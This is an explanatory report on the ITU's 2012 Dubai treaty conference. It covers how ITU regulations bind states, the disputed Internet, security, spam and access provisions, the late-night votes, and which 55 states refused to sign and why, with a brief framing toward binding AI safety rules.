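# The 2012 telecom treaty dispute and the prospects for binding AI safety rules from UN agencies

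## What is the ITU, and how do its treaties bind states?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, based in Geneva, with 194 member states. In December 2012 its members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a 1988 treaty on cross-border telecom services. Eighty-nine states signed the revised treaty and 55, more than a third of those eligible, did not. They disagreed mostly about the Internet, and whether governments alone should make rules for it or share that job with companies, engineers and civil society groups. The dispute bears on whether a UN technical agency could set binding safety rules for the most capable AI systems, because the ITU had the legal power to make binding rules and many states still did not sign the treaty.

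Twenty European states founded the ITU in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, because telegrams crossing borders needed common equipment, common operating instructions and an agreed way of charging. It later took on radio and the telephone, adopted its present name in 1932, and became a UN specialised agency under a 1947 agreement.

### Members, sectors and votes

Article 1 of the ITU Constitution lists many purposes. The most important in practice are preventing interference between radio stations in different countries, standardising telecommunications worldwide, and helping developing countries build networks. The article also empowers the ITU to make regulations.

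Three sectors carry out the ITU's work. The Radiocommunication Sector handles radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The Telecommunication Standardization Sector studies technical, operating and tariff questions and issues standards on them. The Telecommunication Development Sector organises assistance to poorer countries. Around 900 companies, universities and other organisations also belong to the ITU, many of them as "Sector Members" of one or more sectors. They help draft and adopt a sector's standards but have no vote when states negotiate a treaty.

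Each member state has one vote, whatever its size or the amount it pays. The highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years, sets general policy, elects the leadership and can amend the Constitution. At the latest conference, in Doha in November 2026, member states re-elected Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin to a second term with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Between conferences, a Council of elected member states governs on behalf of all members.

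A state can lose its vote either by owing two years' worth of dues or by signing the founding treaty and then leaving it unratified for more than two years. ITU's plain-language guide *What's the difference between types of texts?* reported that 17 of the then 193 member states had no vote.

### Four kinds of text

The ITU produces texts of very different legal weight, and people who argue about its powers often blur them.

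The Constitution and the Convention together form the ITU's founding treaty and take precedence over its other rules. The Constitution covers structure, powers and general obligations, while ITU's *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union* (1992) covers how the organisation runs, including how it convenes conferences. States ratify both in a single instrument. If the two conflict, the Constitution prevails.

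The Administrative Regulations are also treaties. Article 4 of the ITU Constitution names two sets, the ITRs and the Radio Regulations. The Radio Regulations allocate radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Article 4 describes both sets as binding on all member states, but Article 54 heavily qualifies this.

A Resolution is a conference decision that directs the ITU itself. It can give the Council or the secretariat binding instructions, but in principle it does not bind states. One of the disputed Dubai texts was a Resolution.

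A Recommendation here is a voluntary technical standard. The 1988 treaty often refers to Recommendations, but under Article 1.4 of ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations* (1989), these references do not give them the legal status of the treaty. Under Article 1.6, operators should follow them only as far as practicable.

### From proposal to obligation

Under Article 25 of the ITU Constitution, a world conference on international telecommunications can revise the ITRs in part or, in exceptional cases, completely. ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union* require a member state that wants such a conference to propose it to the Plenipotentiary Conference. The Dubai meeting was one of these world conferences.

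The secretariat asks member states to send their proposals at least four months before the conference opens. Only states may submit them, not ITU officials or observers. At the conference, delegates cannot discuss a proposal until a second delegation supports it.

ITU conferences customarily decide almost everything by consensus, and the chair may "sound out" the room to avoid a formal vote. A vote requires more than half of the accredited delegations with voting rights to be present or represented. A proposal passes if a simple majority of those voting yes or no support it, and fails on a tie. Abstentions do not count unless they exceed half of all votes cast, in which case the conference postpones the matter to a later meeting. Amending the Constitution requires the support of two-thirds of all accredited delegations with voting rights. The full conference considers the text of a revised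 regulation in two readings, and delegations then choose whether to sign the "Final Acts".

A bare majority can adopt a new regulation over the objections of all other states, but it cannot bind them to it. Under Article 54 of the ITU Constitution, a revision enters into force only for states that have told the Secretary-General of their consent before the date it takes effect. A state can do this by depositing a formal ratification or simply sending a notice.

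The rules are stricter for a state that signs and then delays. The revision applies to that state provisionally from the day it enters into force, unless the state objected to this when it signed. If the state still has not announced a decision 36 months later, it is treated as having consented. This is a narrow form of tacit acceptance, the procedure by which a new rule binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Here the deadline applies only to states that signed. The revision will not bind a state that refuses to sign, even if that state takes no further action.

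Some states reject even the narrow form of tacit consent. República de Colombia's *Decreto 2060 de 1999* (1999) contains a declaration that Colombia is a party to ITU instruments only where it has expressly consented to each one after completing its own constitutional procedures, and that it does not accept presumed or tacit consent. The ITU guide similarly states that no country can be forced to implement the ITRs, because each has to ratify the treaty and pass it into national law. This is correct for a state that never signs, but it oversimplifies the position of a state that signs and then does nothing.

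A state that refuses a revision remains bound by the older rules. When a state ratifies the Constitution, it also consents to the regulations that earlier conferences adopted, subject to its reservations, and those stay in force for it until a revision it has accepted replaces them. Different ITU members can therefore be bound by different versions of the same treaty, as they have been with the ITRs since the 2012 version took effect.

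A state can also accept only part of a treaty by making a reservation, a formal statement that exempts it from the rest. Under Article 10.3 of the 1988 ITU regulations, other states may ignore any provision covered by a reservation in their dealings with the state that made it. Delegations attached some seventy statements to the 1988 text. Many were general warnings that a government would protect its interests if others broke the rules, but Nigeria's went much further and kept the right to accept or reject all or some of the provisions.

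### When a state breaks a rule

Article 6 of the ITU Constitution requires member states to follow the regulations in the international telecom services they run, and to make the operators they authorise follow them too. Companies thus have no direct obligation to the ITU, and each government must enforce at home any rule it agrees to.

If the government fails to do so, the ITU has very little power to make it comply. Article 39 commits members to inform one another about infringements and, as appropriate, to help one another deal with them. Article 56 lets states settle disputes over the treaties by negotiation, through diplomatic channels or by any other method they agree on. If they use none of these, either side may go to arbitration. A separate protocol makes settlement compulsory, but only between states that have chosen to join it. The Constitution does not provide for fines, inspections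 or expulsion, and neither of the two grounds for losing a vote involves breaking a regulation.

A state harmed by a breach could respond on its own, since Article 35 lets any member suspend telecom service, either generally or with particular countries, as long as it notifies the others. But suspending service also harms the state that does it, by cutting off its own citizens and firms. States probably comply less because of this threat than because an operator that ignores agreed procedures has trouble connecting calls.

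Military systems are largely exempt from these rules. Under Article 48, states keep their "entire freedom" over military radio installations. These installations should respect the rules on distress calls, harmful interference and frequencies "so far as possible", and must in general follow the regulations only when they carry public traffic.

### The 1988 regulations

The ITRs in force when delegates arrived in Dubai came from a conference in Melbourne in late 1988. They took effect on 1 July 1990 and replaced separate telegraph and telephone regulations of 1973. In most countries at that time, a regulated monopoly, often part of the government, ran the telephone network. The treaty's word for such an operator is "administration", and a footnote repeated on nearly every page extends the term to recognised private operators.

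The 1988 International Telecommunication Regulations are a short text of ten articles and three appendices, and few of their obligations are strict. States "shall endeavour" to make international services generally available to the public. Operators decide by mutual agreement which routes their traffic takes and what services they offer each other. Distress calls get absolute priority where technically practicable. But a state that suspends international service must notify the ITU Secretary-General immediately.

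The most detailed provisions concern money. When a person in one country phones a person in another, the caller's operator collects the whole charge, but the operator at the other end has also done work. Under the 1988 rules, the two operators agree on an "accounting rate" for the traffic between them and divide it into a "terminal share" for each end and, if the call passes through a third country, a "transit share" for the operator there. Each country separately sets the "collection charge" that its callers pay.

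Suppose two operators agree on an accounting rate of $1.00 a minute and split it evenly. In one quarter, customers in country A make 10 million minutes of calls to country B, and customers in B make 6 million minutes to A. A's operator owes $5 million and B's owes $3 million, so A's pays the difference of $2 million. Under the appendix on accounting, the operators exchange monthly accounts and settle each quarter's balance within two months of the statement, and a creditor may charge interest of up to 6% a year on late payment. Countries that receive more calls than they make gain from this arrangement. A country with many emigrants phoning home, for example, could earn a steady income in foreign currency.

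Article 9 lets states allow operators, or "other organizations or persons", to make "special arrangements" outside this system. They can agree with counterparts in another country to build and use networks for specialised needs, on whatever financial and technical terms the parties choose. Both governments have to permit the arrangement, and it should not cause technical harm to other countries' networks. For example, a company could link its offices in two countries over a private network, and the parties could price the traffic as they liked.

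ITU members still disagree about how much this article mattered. The ITU has convened an Expert Group on the ITRs three times since 2017 to review the treaty. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that some members credit the special-arrangements provisions in particular with helping telecom services spread worldwide, while others credit competition and investment and see little role for the treaty. Some hold that most operators never mention the ITRs in their contracts but still rely on them to avoid accounting rates, which would make the special-arrangements provisions the most valuable part of the treaty. Contracts that do not cite the treaty are consistent with both views, so the contracts alone cannot show which is right.

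### Who ran the Internet, and what Tunis left open

None of the main bodies that coordinated the Internet and set its technical standards in 2012 belonged to the ITU. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinated domain names and the global pool of numerical addresses under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The contract gave the US government an oversight role that no other government had. Regional registries distributed the addresses to network operators. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers who take part as individuals, wrote the protocols, the technical rules by which computers exchange data. Its standards are voluntary and spread when network operators and software makers adopt them.

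In this approach, called multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society help make the rules alongside governments. In intergovernmental governance, only states decide, as they do at an ITU treaty conference. APNIC, the registry that manages Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, observed regional preparations for the Dubai conference but had no formal say. In *World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2012), APNIC argued that the ITRs had worked well for telephony but were difficult to apply to the Internet.

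Governments had already argued over Internet governance at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Geneva meeting ended without agreement and handed the problem to a UN working group. In July 2005 that group proposed four models, ranging from a stronger committee of governments inside ICANN to a new international council that would take over the US oversight role. The United States was open to wider involvement but would not give up control of the root zone file, the master list of the Internet's top-level domains.

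The compromise, WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), contains language that both camps could quote. Paragraph 35 reserves authority over Internet-related public policy to states, as their sovereign right. Paragraph 55 credits the existing arrangements, in which the private sector leads day-to-day operations, with having worked well. Paragraph 29 calls for management of the Internet to be "multilateral", the word the intergovernmental camp wanted, and in the same sentence for the full involvement of business and civil society.

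The Tunis summit led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that is open to everyone, has "no oversight function" and produces nothing binding. It also called for a process of "enhanced cooperation", meant to let governments carry out their role in international Internet policy "on an equal footing", though not in technical and operational matters. The UN Secretary-General was to start this process by the end of March 2006.

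The Tunis negotiators did not say which body would host this cooperation, what it could decide, or whether it affected the American role at ICANN. When a later UN working group asked for views, one respondent argued, in answers published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that the term "enhanced cooperation" was deliberately vague. The respondent said it placated governments that wanted more control, committed the United States to nothing specific, and let both sides pretend they had solved the problem. The respondent was a critic of the Tunis text, but its wording supports the criticism. As late as 2013, a policy-forum backgrounder from the ITU (2013) described the forum and enhanced cooperation as two distinct processes, so a government unhappy with the forum could argue that the enhanced cooperation agreed at Tunis was overdue. The ITU, with its one vote per state and its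 power to make treaties, was an obvious place to ask for it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as developers build better ones. A binding commitment is an obligation under international law to which a state has consented. Company safety pledges and ITU Resolutions and Recommendations are not binding commitments in this sense.

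## What was proposed in Dubai in 2012, and what did the final text say?

The conference opened in Dubai on 3 December 2012. Almost 1,600 delegates from 151 member states attended, and their governments submitted 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Many dealt with accounting, maritime billing or roaming charges. A smaller number concerned the Internet, and these caused most of the dispute. Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's Secretary-General, had declared that the conference was not about the Internet or its governance, but he could not keep the subject out because an ITU conference has to consider whatever its member states submit.

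### What states asked for

An index of proposals that ITU (2012) circulated three days before the opening indicates how far apart the regions were on money. The European group wanted to replace all thirteen numbered provisions of the 1988 article on charging and accounting with two of its own. The Arab group wanted to keep several of them and insert eight new ones before them, and the African group wanted to add nine.

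The best-known proposal about money came from ETNO, the trade association of Europe's telephone companies, which wanted the network sending Internet traffic to pay the network receiving it. Telephone operators already paid each other this way, but on the Internet each side mostly pays its own provider for a connection. Under ETNO's plan, a video company with viewers in a hundred countries could have ended up paying operators in all of them, directly or through its own provider. The final treaty contains no such rule. *Disaster averted, but still a lot not to like*, a statement by the digital-rights group Access Now published by Scoop, listed the omission among the conference's good results.

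Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network-equipment company Cisco, traced what happened to each of the Internet proposals. Cisco had a commercial interest in the outcome, but their descriptions of the final clauses match the official text. They found that one part of the payment dispute survived, concerning dealings between network operators and companies that offer applications over those networks. Delegates moved it from the treaty into a Resolution on international traffic and replaced the reference to application companies with "providers of international services", a phrase that Pepper and Sharp thought ambiguous enough to cover the same companies. The Resolution mostly has an ITU study group look into invoices, payment and fraud.

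Several governments also wanted the treaty to confirm their authority over the Internet within their borders. Some proposals would have defined "Internet" and given each state the right to regulate its "national segment". At the end of the first week, Algeria, Bahrain, China, Iraq, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates announced a joint draft giving states the right to manage the Internet, including its names, numbers and addresses. The draft would have given states a claim, in an ITU text, to work that ICANN and the regional registries were doing. The United States, the United Kingdom and others got every mention of the Internet removed from the treaty itself, in exchange for a non-binding Resolution on the subject.

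A milder proposal, which lasted until the final evening, would have extended the ITU's rules on telephone numbers to "naming, addressing and identification". Tanzania, speaking for the African group, asked to add those words to the paragraph on numbering, arguing that ITU standards already dealt with such matters. Canada refused, and Tanzania withdrew the request. The final paragraphs commit states only to try to prevent the misuse of telephone numbers and to have the caller's number passed on. Access Now still objected that the treaty left "calling line identification" undefined and that later ITU standards could extend it to the Internet. This looks overstated, since the 2012 treaty keeps the 1988 rule that references to ITU standards do not give them treaty status.

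Other states wanted to know, or even decide, which routes their international traffic took. The sponsors dropped the demand for control before the conference opened and argued in Dubai only for a right to know. Access Now said this could have led to surveillance and would have required costly changes to the Internet's architecture. The final text leaves the choice of routes to operators, much as the 1988 text did.

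### Leaked drafts and the takeover story

The ITU shared its preparatory drafts only with members. In June 2012 two researchers at George Mason University in Virginia launched WCITLeaks, a website that published drafts insiders sent them. Advocacy groups could then comment on texts they would otherwise not have seen. On 19 October, more than six weeks before the conference, the free-expression group Article 19 published a legal analysis of an early draft. *WCIT* (2012), an article by a staff member of EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, links to a draft on WCITLeaks dated 13 December, the day before the signing.

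A preparatory draft lists rival options side by side, including those with few supporters, so readers of a leaked copy saw the most drastic ideas with little indication of how likely they were to be adopted. In *The New International Telecommunication Regulations and the Internet*, a review of a book on the treaty by the former ITU official Richard Hill, Powers (2014) recalled that news of a UN effort to take control of the Internet "spread like wildfire". In *What did the WCIT really do*, a review of the same book, the Internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller (2014) remembered "anger, polarization, mistrust and (sometimes) hysteria". Hill blamed the press coverage partly on a "misinformation campaign", according to a summary in Intellectual Property Watch's *Criticism Of The 2012 ITRs Not Valid, Says Former Senior ITU Official* (2013).

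The ITU replied that it had run one of the most open treaty conferences ever held. Its *New global telecoms treaty agreed in Dubai* (2012) lists webcasts and captions of all the main sessions, and a public consultation that drew 31 submissions. But the consultation opened only in mid-August, and the webcasts began in December, after people had been arguing over the leaked drafts for months.

Governments proposed national control of the Internet and pressed for it in Dubai, so the alarm had a real basis, but the drafts justified it much more than the final treaty did. Access Now's *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) concluded that the proposals most threatening to an open Internet were not in the final text, though it still saw risks in what remained. It is hard to say how much the leaks changed any government's position.

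### Who the treaty covers, and the exclusion of content

Hill, who wrote the fullest defence of the final text, had headed the secretariat team that dealt with the substance of the conference, so he was defending a process he had helped to run. In *Non Accession to the ITRs Considered Harmful*, a short version of his legal argument, Hill (2013) counted six disputed paragraphs among the 77 in the main text, plus one of the five Resolutions.

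One dispute was about which companies the treaty should cover. The 1988 rules covered government operators and recognised private ones, but some states wanted to refer simply to "operating agencies", which the ITU Constitution defines broadly enough to include almost anyone running equipment for an international telecom service. Panama suggested a compromise, "authorized operating agencies", meaning operators that a state has authorised or recognised to offer international telecom services to the public.

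Critics read the new term in opposite ways. According to Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)*, some states thought it covered Internet service providers, particularly because the treaty defines telecommunication to include any transmission of signs, images or sounds by wire or radio. Access Now thought it probably covered government and military networks but apparently not Internet companies. Hill answered that the term only aligned the treaty with the ITU Constitution, while the British delegation said it left the two texts inconsistent. The practical effect was probably small, because although a government could count the Internet providers it licenses as "authorized", it could already regulate them at home without a treaty.

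The delegates also added a sentence to Article 1 to calm fears about censorship: "These Regulations do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications." The conference chairman, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, had first proposed covering telecom services "to the exclusion of their content". Iran, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, objected that this might exclude the transmission of information altogether and proposed the final wording, which nobody opposed.

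Hill's defence of the articles on security and spam relies almost entirely on the sentence excluding content. That sentence did not satisfy critics, who thought other articles brought content back in. The British delegation complained that everyone had agreed to leave content out and yet "content issues keep coming up".

### Security and spam

Delegates knew these two articles as 5A and 5B, but they are Articles 6 and 7 in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013).

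Before the conference, several states proposed provisions on cybersecurity and information security, a term that can include control over what people publish. The final Article 6 mentions neither. Under it, states "shall individually and collectively endeavour to ensure" that international networks are secure and robust, and to avoid technical harm to them.

EDRi's article reported that many people saw the vague wording as a way to legitimise censorship and sweeping surveillance. Pepper and Sharp considered the text a great improvement on the proposals but worried that the word "collectively" would encourage security talks between governments alone. Even a sympathetic reader, the law professor Rolf Weber, gave "security" as an example of the treaty's vague terms in his foreword to Hill's *The New International Telecommunication Regulations and the Internet* (2014).

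Hill replied that Article 1's exclusion of content applies to the whole treaty, including the security article, so no government could cite that article as a legal basis for censorship. This is a sound reading of the text, but it answers concerns about censorship better than concerns about surveillance. A state can record who communicates with whom, when and for how long without looking at what they say, and the exclusion of content would not obviously rule that out.

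Article 7, on spam, came largely from African countries, which said that junk email used up a large share of their international bandwidth. This matters more where capacity is scarce and expensive. The article provides that states "should endeavour to take necessary measures" against "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" and encourages them to cooperate. Delegates had removed the word "spam" from the text, which some countries regretted.

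Opponents argued that identifying spam requires judging a message's content, so the article would give governments a pretext to filter email. Pepper and Sharp added that the article contains no exception for broadcasters or emergency alerts, so read literally, it could apply to a tsunami warning sent to thousands of phones. They also thought many of the article's supporters did not understand how network operators already fight spam.

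Hill pointed out that some measures against spam do not depend on content. For example, a network can block a machine that sends abnormal volumes of mail without reading any of it. He argued that a government that believed no such measures existed should regard the article as having no effect, and could sign the treaty with a reservation stating that it would not apply the article.

Hill went further and claimed, less convincingly, that the article, read together with Article 1, obliges states not to deal with the content of spam, so governments that refused to sign were rejecting a limit on censorship. But a treaty that does not address a subject normally leaves states free to act on it. Hill accepted that a country might impose content filtering and said only that it could not cite the treaty as its legal basis. The text therefore seems to give censors no new powers and place no new limits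 on them.

### Human rights and the right of access

The preamble contains two new sentences on rights. In the first, member states affirm that they will implement the treaty in a way that "respects and upholds their human rights obligations". Poland had raised the subject at the start of the conference, and supporters wanted some protection against misuse of the articles on security and spam. The United States wanted to add that the treaty did not change these obligations "in any way", but the chairman left this out because an earlier session had not accepted it.

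Other delegations considered the sentence one-sided because it mentioned states' duties but no corresponding right. They wanted a second sentence, which in its final form recognises a "right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services".

According to Pepper and Sharp, this sentence grew out of a proposal from Sudan and Cuba for a right of states to reach Internet websites, aimed at American and European sanctions. An intermediate version appeared in a draft of 11 December. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Internet Issues Still In Draft New Telecom Rules* (2012) quoted it with most of the wording still in brackets, which usually mark text that delegates have not agreed on. It would have had states refrain from "discriminatory actions" that could impede another state's access to networks. The chairman left it out of his final package because he could not find a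 version that everyone would accept.

Opponents of the sentence on access said that human rights belong to individuals, and that a telecom conference was the wrong place to invent a right for states. It was also unclear whose services a state would have a right to. EDRi's article mentioned an argument that governments could use the sentence to force Internet companies to serve certain territories or organisations.

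Hill replied that the sentence adds nothing because it only recognises rights and duties that already exist under the ITU Constitution, above all Article 35 on the suspension of services. The text gives good support for this view. The Constitution takes precedence over the regulations, the sentence does not require anyone in particular to provide access, and Article 9 of the new treaty still refers to a state's right to suspend service. But if Hill is right, countries under sanctions gained no legal protection from the sentence, even though the conference argued over it for most of an evening.

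### The Internet Resolution

Resolution 3 is titled "To foster an enabling environment for the greater growth of the Internet". It invites states to set out their positions on Internet issues "within the mandate of ITU" at the organisation's meetings, and to consult the companies, engineers and others concerned. It also instructs the Secretary-General to continue helping the ITU play "an active and constructive role" in developing broadband and the multistakeholder model of the Internet described in paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda.

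Critics objected mainly to that last reference. Paragraph 35 reserves Internet-related public policy to states, so the Resolution, while praising the multistakeholder model, defines it in a way that gives companies and civil society no part in policy. Several countries asked for a balancing reference to paragraph 55, which recognizes that the existing arrangements have worked well, but did not get it. The Resolution's introduction also repeats a line from the Tunis summit that "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". EDRi argued that the Resolution took the ITU beyond its technical remit.

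Hill answered that a Resolution cannot expand the ITU's role or alter what states agreed at Tunis, and that this one promotes consultation with everyone involved. He is right about the legal limits, but his summary covers only the operative part. It omits the line about governments' equal role, the part most useful to states that wanted the ITU to do more.

Some critics also misdescribed the Resolution. Access Now's statement quoted it as telling the Secretary-General to help the ITU play an active role "in... the internet", leaving out words about broadband and the multistakeholder model. A reader of the shortened quotation would think the conference had given the ITU a role in running the Internet, but the full sentence is much vaguer.

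### The last two nights

The Resolution caused a crisis on the night of 12–13 December because of how the chairman, Al Ghanim, had it adopted. The United States and European countries had just spoken against it. Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, said that his country had "not come to this conference in anticipation of a discussion on the internet". Ermert (2012) reported from Dubai, in *WCIT Split After Split "Vote" On Internet Governance Resolution*, that at about 1:30 in the morning Al Ghanim asked for a sense of the room, delegates held up their name plates, and he declared that a majority had adopted the Resolution.

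New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected. Techdirt's *ITU Goes Back On Multiple Promises* quotes Touré's promise before the conference that there would be no voting, because "voting means winners and losers". Spain's delegate said that his country might have acted differently if it had known this was a vote. Al Ghanim replied that it had not been one. When New Zealand later asked the conference to record that it had voted against the Resolution, the ITU transcript shows him repeating that he had only taken "the temperature of the room" and had found a large majority in favour.

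EDRi's article acknowledged that counting raised name plates was common ITU practice, though that emerged only later. Delegates who did not know the custom saw the chairman count the plates and announce a result, which looks very much like a vote. *Sorting out the past 36 hours at the WCIT*, by the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, welcomed the chairman's clarification but warned that dubious procedures would damage the legitimacy of the whole conference.

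By the afternoon of 13 December the delegates still had not agreed on whom the treaty covered, or on security and spam. A Slovenian official told Ermert that the conference needed a "miracle". At 7:30 that evening Al Ghanim presented a package of compromises and said delegates had already agreed to more than 95% of it. ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 14* (2012), a rough transcript made from live captions, records the rest of the evening.

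Argentina supported the package on behalf of more than a dozen countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Turkey said it was ready to sign the next day. Then Nigeria, speaking for all of Africa, asked for the sentence on human rights to include a right of access for states. The United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom refused. China answered that states have human rights too, and that more than 50 developing countries supported the request. Botswana argued that a state needs access before it can offer services to its citizens. Togo's delegate asked what purpose the treaty served if it did not recognise such a right.

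Al Ghanim, the chairman, suggested making the right of access a separate sentence so that nobody would confuse it with human rights. Switzerland, Denmark and the Czech Republic were still opposed. Touré advised him to keep the original text and leave human rights to the UN Human Rights Council. Al Ghanim tried several times to move on, and Iraq's delegate urged everyone to finish.

Iran then moved to close the debate and put the African proposal to a vote. Some delegates did not understand what they were voting on, and the ITU's legal adviser had to explain the two steps. The motion to close the debate passed by 93 votes to none, with 16 abstentions. The proposed sentence then passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. It needed 56 votes, a majority of the 110 cast for or against. Al Ghanim immediately declared the whole package adopted.

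Kramer said that the United States could not sign the agreement in its current form. He said the Internet had brought enormous benefits over 24 years "all without UN Regulation", and objected to the provisions on spam and Internet governance. He did not mention the sentence that had just passed, but the British delegate, who spoke next, said it could open the treaty to Internet and content issues. Denmark and the Czech Republic also said they would not sign, while others, including Sweden, Poland, Kenya and Costa Rica, wanted to consult their governments first.

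The delegates met again at 11:30 that night. ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 15* (2012) records that the chairman took them through the treaty twice, article by article, and got each article approved with only small corrections. Nobody reopened the disputed clauses, because governments that objected to them could now decline to sign. Australia announced that it would not sign and said it could not accept the Internet in the treaty or the accompanying Resolutions. Touré repeated that the treaty text contained no provisions on the Internet. Delegations had until 2 a.m. to file their reservations, and the signing ceremony was that afternoon.

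## Why did 55 states refuse to sign?

ITU's *Final Transcript* (2012), the rough captions of the closing session, records that 26 delegations had signed before the signing ceremony began on the afternoon of 14 December. By the end, 89 had signed and 55 had not. Their reasons for not signing differed, but for the governments that explained themselves, distrust of the ITU as a place to settle Internet questions mattered more than any single clause. Non-signers also gave up little by staying out, since they kept the 1988 rules.

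### The count

A delegation can sign only if its government has given it valid credentials. The credentials committee counted 152 states represented, one of them through a transfer of its powers. Secretary-General Touré put attendance at 151, probably because he left that state out. Of the 152, 144 had valid credentials, so the 55 that refused were 38% of those eligible to sign.

Only some of the 55 states, at least nine, refused to sign. The United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark, the Czech Republic and Australia announced the night before the signing that they would not sign. *On the Results at the WCIT*, a commentary from Benton, an American communications-policy group, also counts Canada, New Zealand and Sweden among those that refused. Costa Rica refused in writing.

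At least nine other states asked for more time. Switzerland, Peru, India, Bulgaria and Poland told the closing session that they had to consult at home. The Philippines and Estonia said much the same in the late session on 13 December, according to ITU's *Finished Transcript* (2012), and Albania and Serbia did so in writing.

The record for the other states is thin and sometimes misleading. ITU's *Declarations and Reservations* (2012) contains near-identical statements from 15 EU members and Croatia, each keeping the right to add reservations "until it shall accede" to the treaty. The Czech Republic used the same wording after saying it would not sign, so the phrase is not a reliable sign that a state planned to join later. Kenya, Colombia, Bulgaria and Cyprus filed statements that begin with "In signing the Final Acts" or similar words, and then did not sign. Delegations had to file by 2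 a.m., so some may have written their statements before their governments decided whether to sign.

Egypt and Qatar signed the treaty on 14 December 2012, a day after warning that they could not. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012), a post by an Asian telecom-policy think tank, lists them among the 13 states that gave this warning.

Signing did not always bind a state either. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the conference, declared that the treaty would not bind it until it sent the ITU a specific notice of consent. Egypt and Thailand made similar declarations.

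### Who signed and who did not

Subtracting ITU's *The following Member States have signed the WCIT-12 Final Acts* from the roll call at the ceremony leaves exactly 55 names. Grouped by region, the result looks like this:

| Region | Signed | Could sign but did not |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 38 | 3 |
| Americas | 18 | 6 |
| Asia and the Pacific, including the Middle East | 26 | 8 |
| Europe and the former Soviet Union | 7 | 38 |
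| Total | 89 | 55 |

Twenty-six of the EU's 27 members could sign, and none did. Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Norway and Switzerland also did not sign. Neither did some poorer or middle-income countries: Kenya, Malawi and Gambia in Africa, Costa Rica, Colombia, Peru and Chile in Latin America, and India, Mongolia and the Philippines in Asia.

China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and all the Arab states that could sign did so. But the signers also included Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, South Africa, Indonesia, Ghana and Uruguay, all democracies. Two governments close to Moscow, Belarus and Armenia, did not sign, although Armenia had joined Russia and four other states in a declaration about ratifying the treaty.

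Hulvey (2022), in *Cyber Sovereignty*, predicted which states would sign using several factors, including how far their UN votes were from those of the United States. The predicted chance of signing was 99% for a state whose votes were as distant as Azerbaijan's and about 5% for Denmark, though Denmark's uncertainty range reached 63%. Members of the Group of 77, a UN coalition of developing countries, had a 97% predicted chance. Countries where fewer people used the Internet were also more likely to sign. Trade dependence on China and defence agreements with the United States made little difference.

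*To Sign or Not to Sign* (2019), an article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, reached a similar result. The best predictors of whether a state signed were a domestic political system at odds with American liberalism and the unequal spread of information technology. Security and trade ties had no effect. American aid seemed to pull autocracies, but not democracies, towards the US position.

Hulvey concludes that China won support by presenting the treaty as a defence of sovereignty. The regression is weak evidence for that, because it mostly measures views and circumstances that predated the Dubai conference, and governments might have signed even if China had not made its case. The regression also treats a signature as a vote for change, so it groups delegations that wanted more time with those that opposed the text.

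### A majority of states, a minority of the economy

By economic weight, the result reverses. World Bank figures for 2012, rounded and at market exchange rates, put world output at about $75 trillion. The ten largest economies that did not sign were:

- the United States, at $16.2 trillion
- Japan, at $6.2 trillion
- Germany, at $3.5 trillion
- the United Kingdom and France, at $2.7 trillion each
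- Italy, at $2.1 trillion
- India and Canada, at $1.8 trillion each
- Australia, at $1.5 trillion
- Spain, at $1.3 trillion

These add up to $39.8 trillion. The other 45 non-signers add roughly $8 trillion, for a total of about $48 trillion. The non-signers were therefore 38% of the eligible states but produced about 64% of the world's $75 trillion in output. The 89 signers produced about a third, and China accounted for a third of that. The World Bank revises its figures, but no plausible revision would change the overall pattern.

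Touré told the closing session that the signers represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without Internet access. But the treaty did not bind most of the world's largest telecom markets. A comfortable majority could still adopt it because each state has one vote.

### What the United States said in 2012 and in 2008

Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, gave five reasons, which Rash (2012) quotes at length in *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies*. Kramer said the treaty should clearly exclude Internet service providers and private and government networks. He called spam a form of content and said regulating it would open the door to regulating political speech. He also said that the ITRs were not a useful venue for network security, and that some governments had tried to bring Internet names and addresses under state control.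 Finally, he objected that the Resolution on the Internet extended the ITU's role despite Touré's assurances that the conference would not deal with the subject.

The transcript records that the American and Canadian delegates both spoke at the closing session and thanked their hosts, and that the American said the differences had arisen "among friends". It does not support Rash's article, which describes the Americans and their allies as walking out before the closing ceremony.

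In March 2008 the United States defended the ITRs to an ITU expert group, disagreeing with those who thought the treaty outdated or little used. It said that American phone companies regularly cited the ITRs in their contracts with foreign operators, and that the treaty's role "remains critical" to the stable flow of international telecommunications. Hill, the former ITU official and a longtime defender of the treaty, quotes this statement in an annex to ITU's *Report of the Sixth Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026). Although Hill chose the passages, they are unambiguous.

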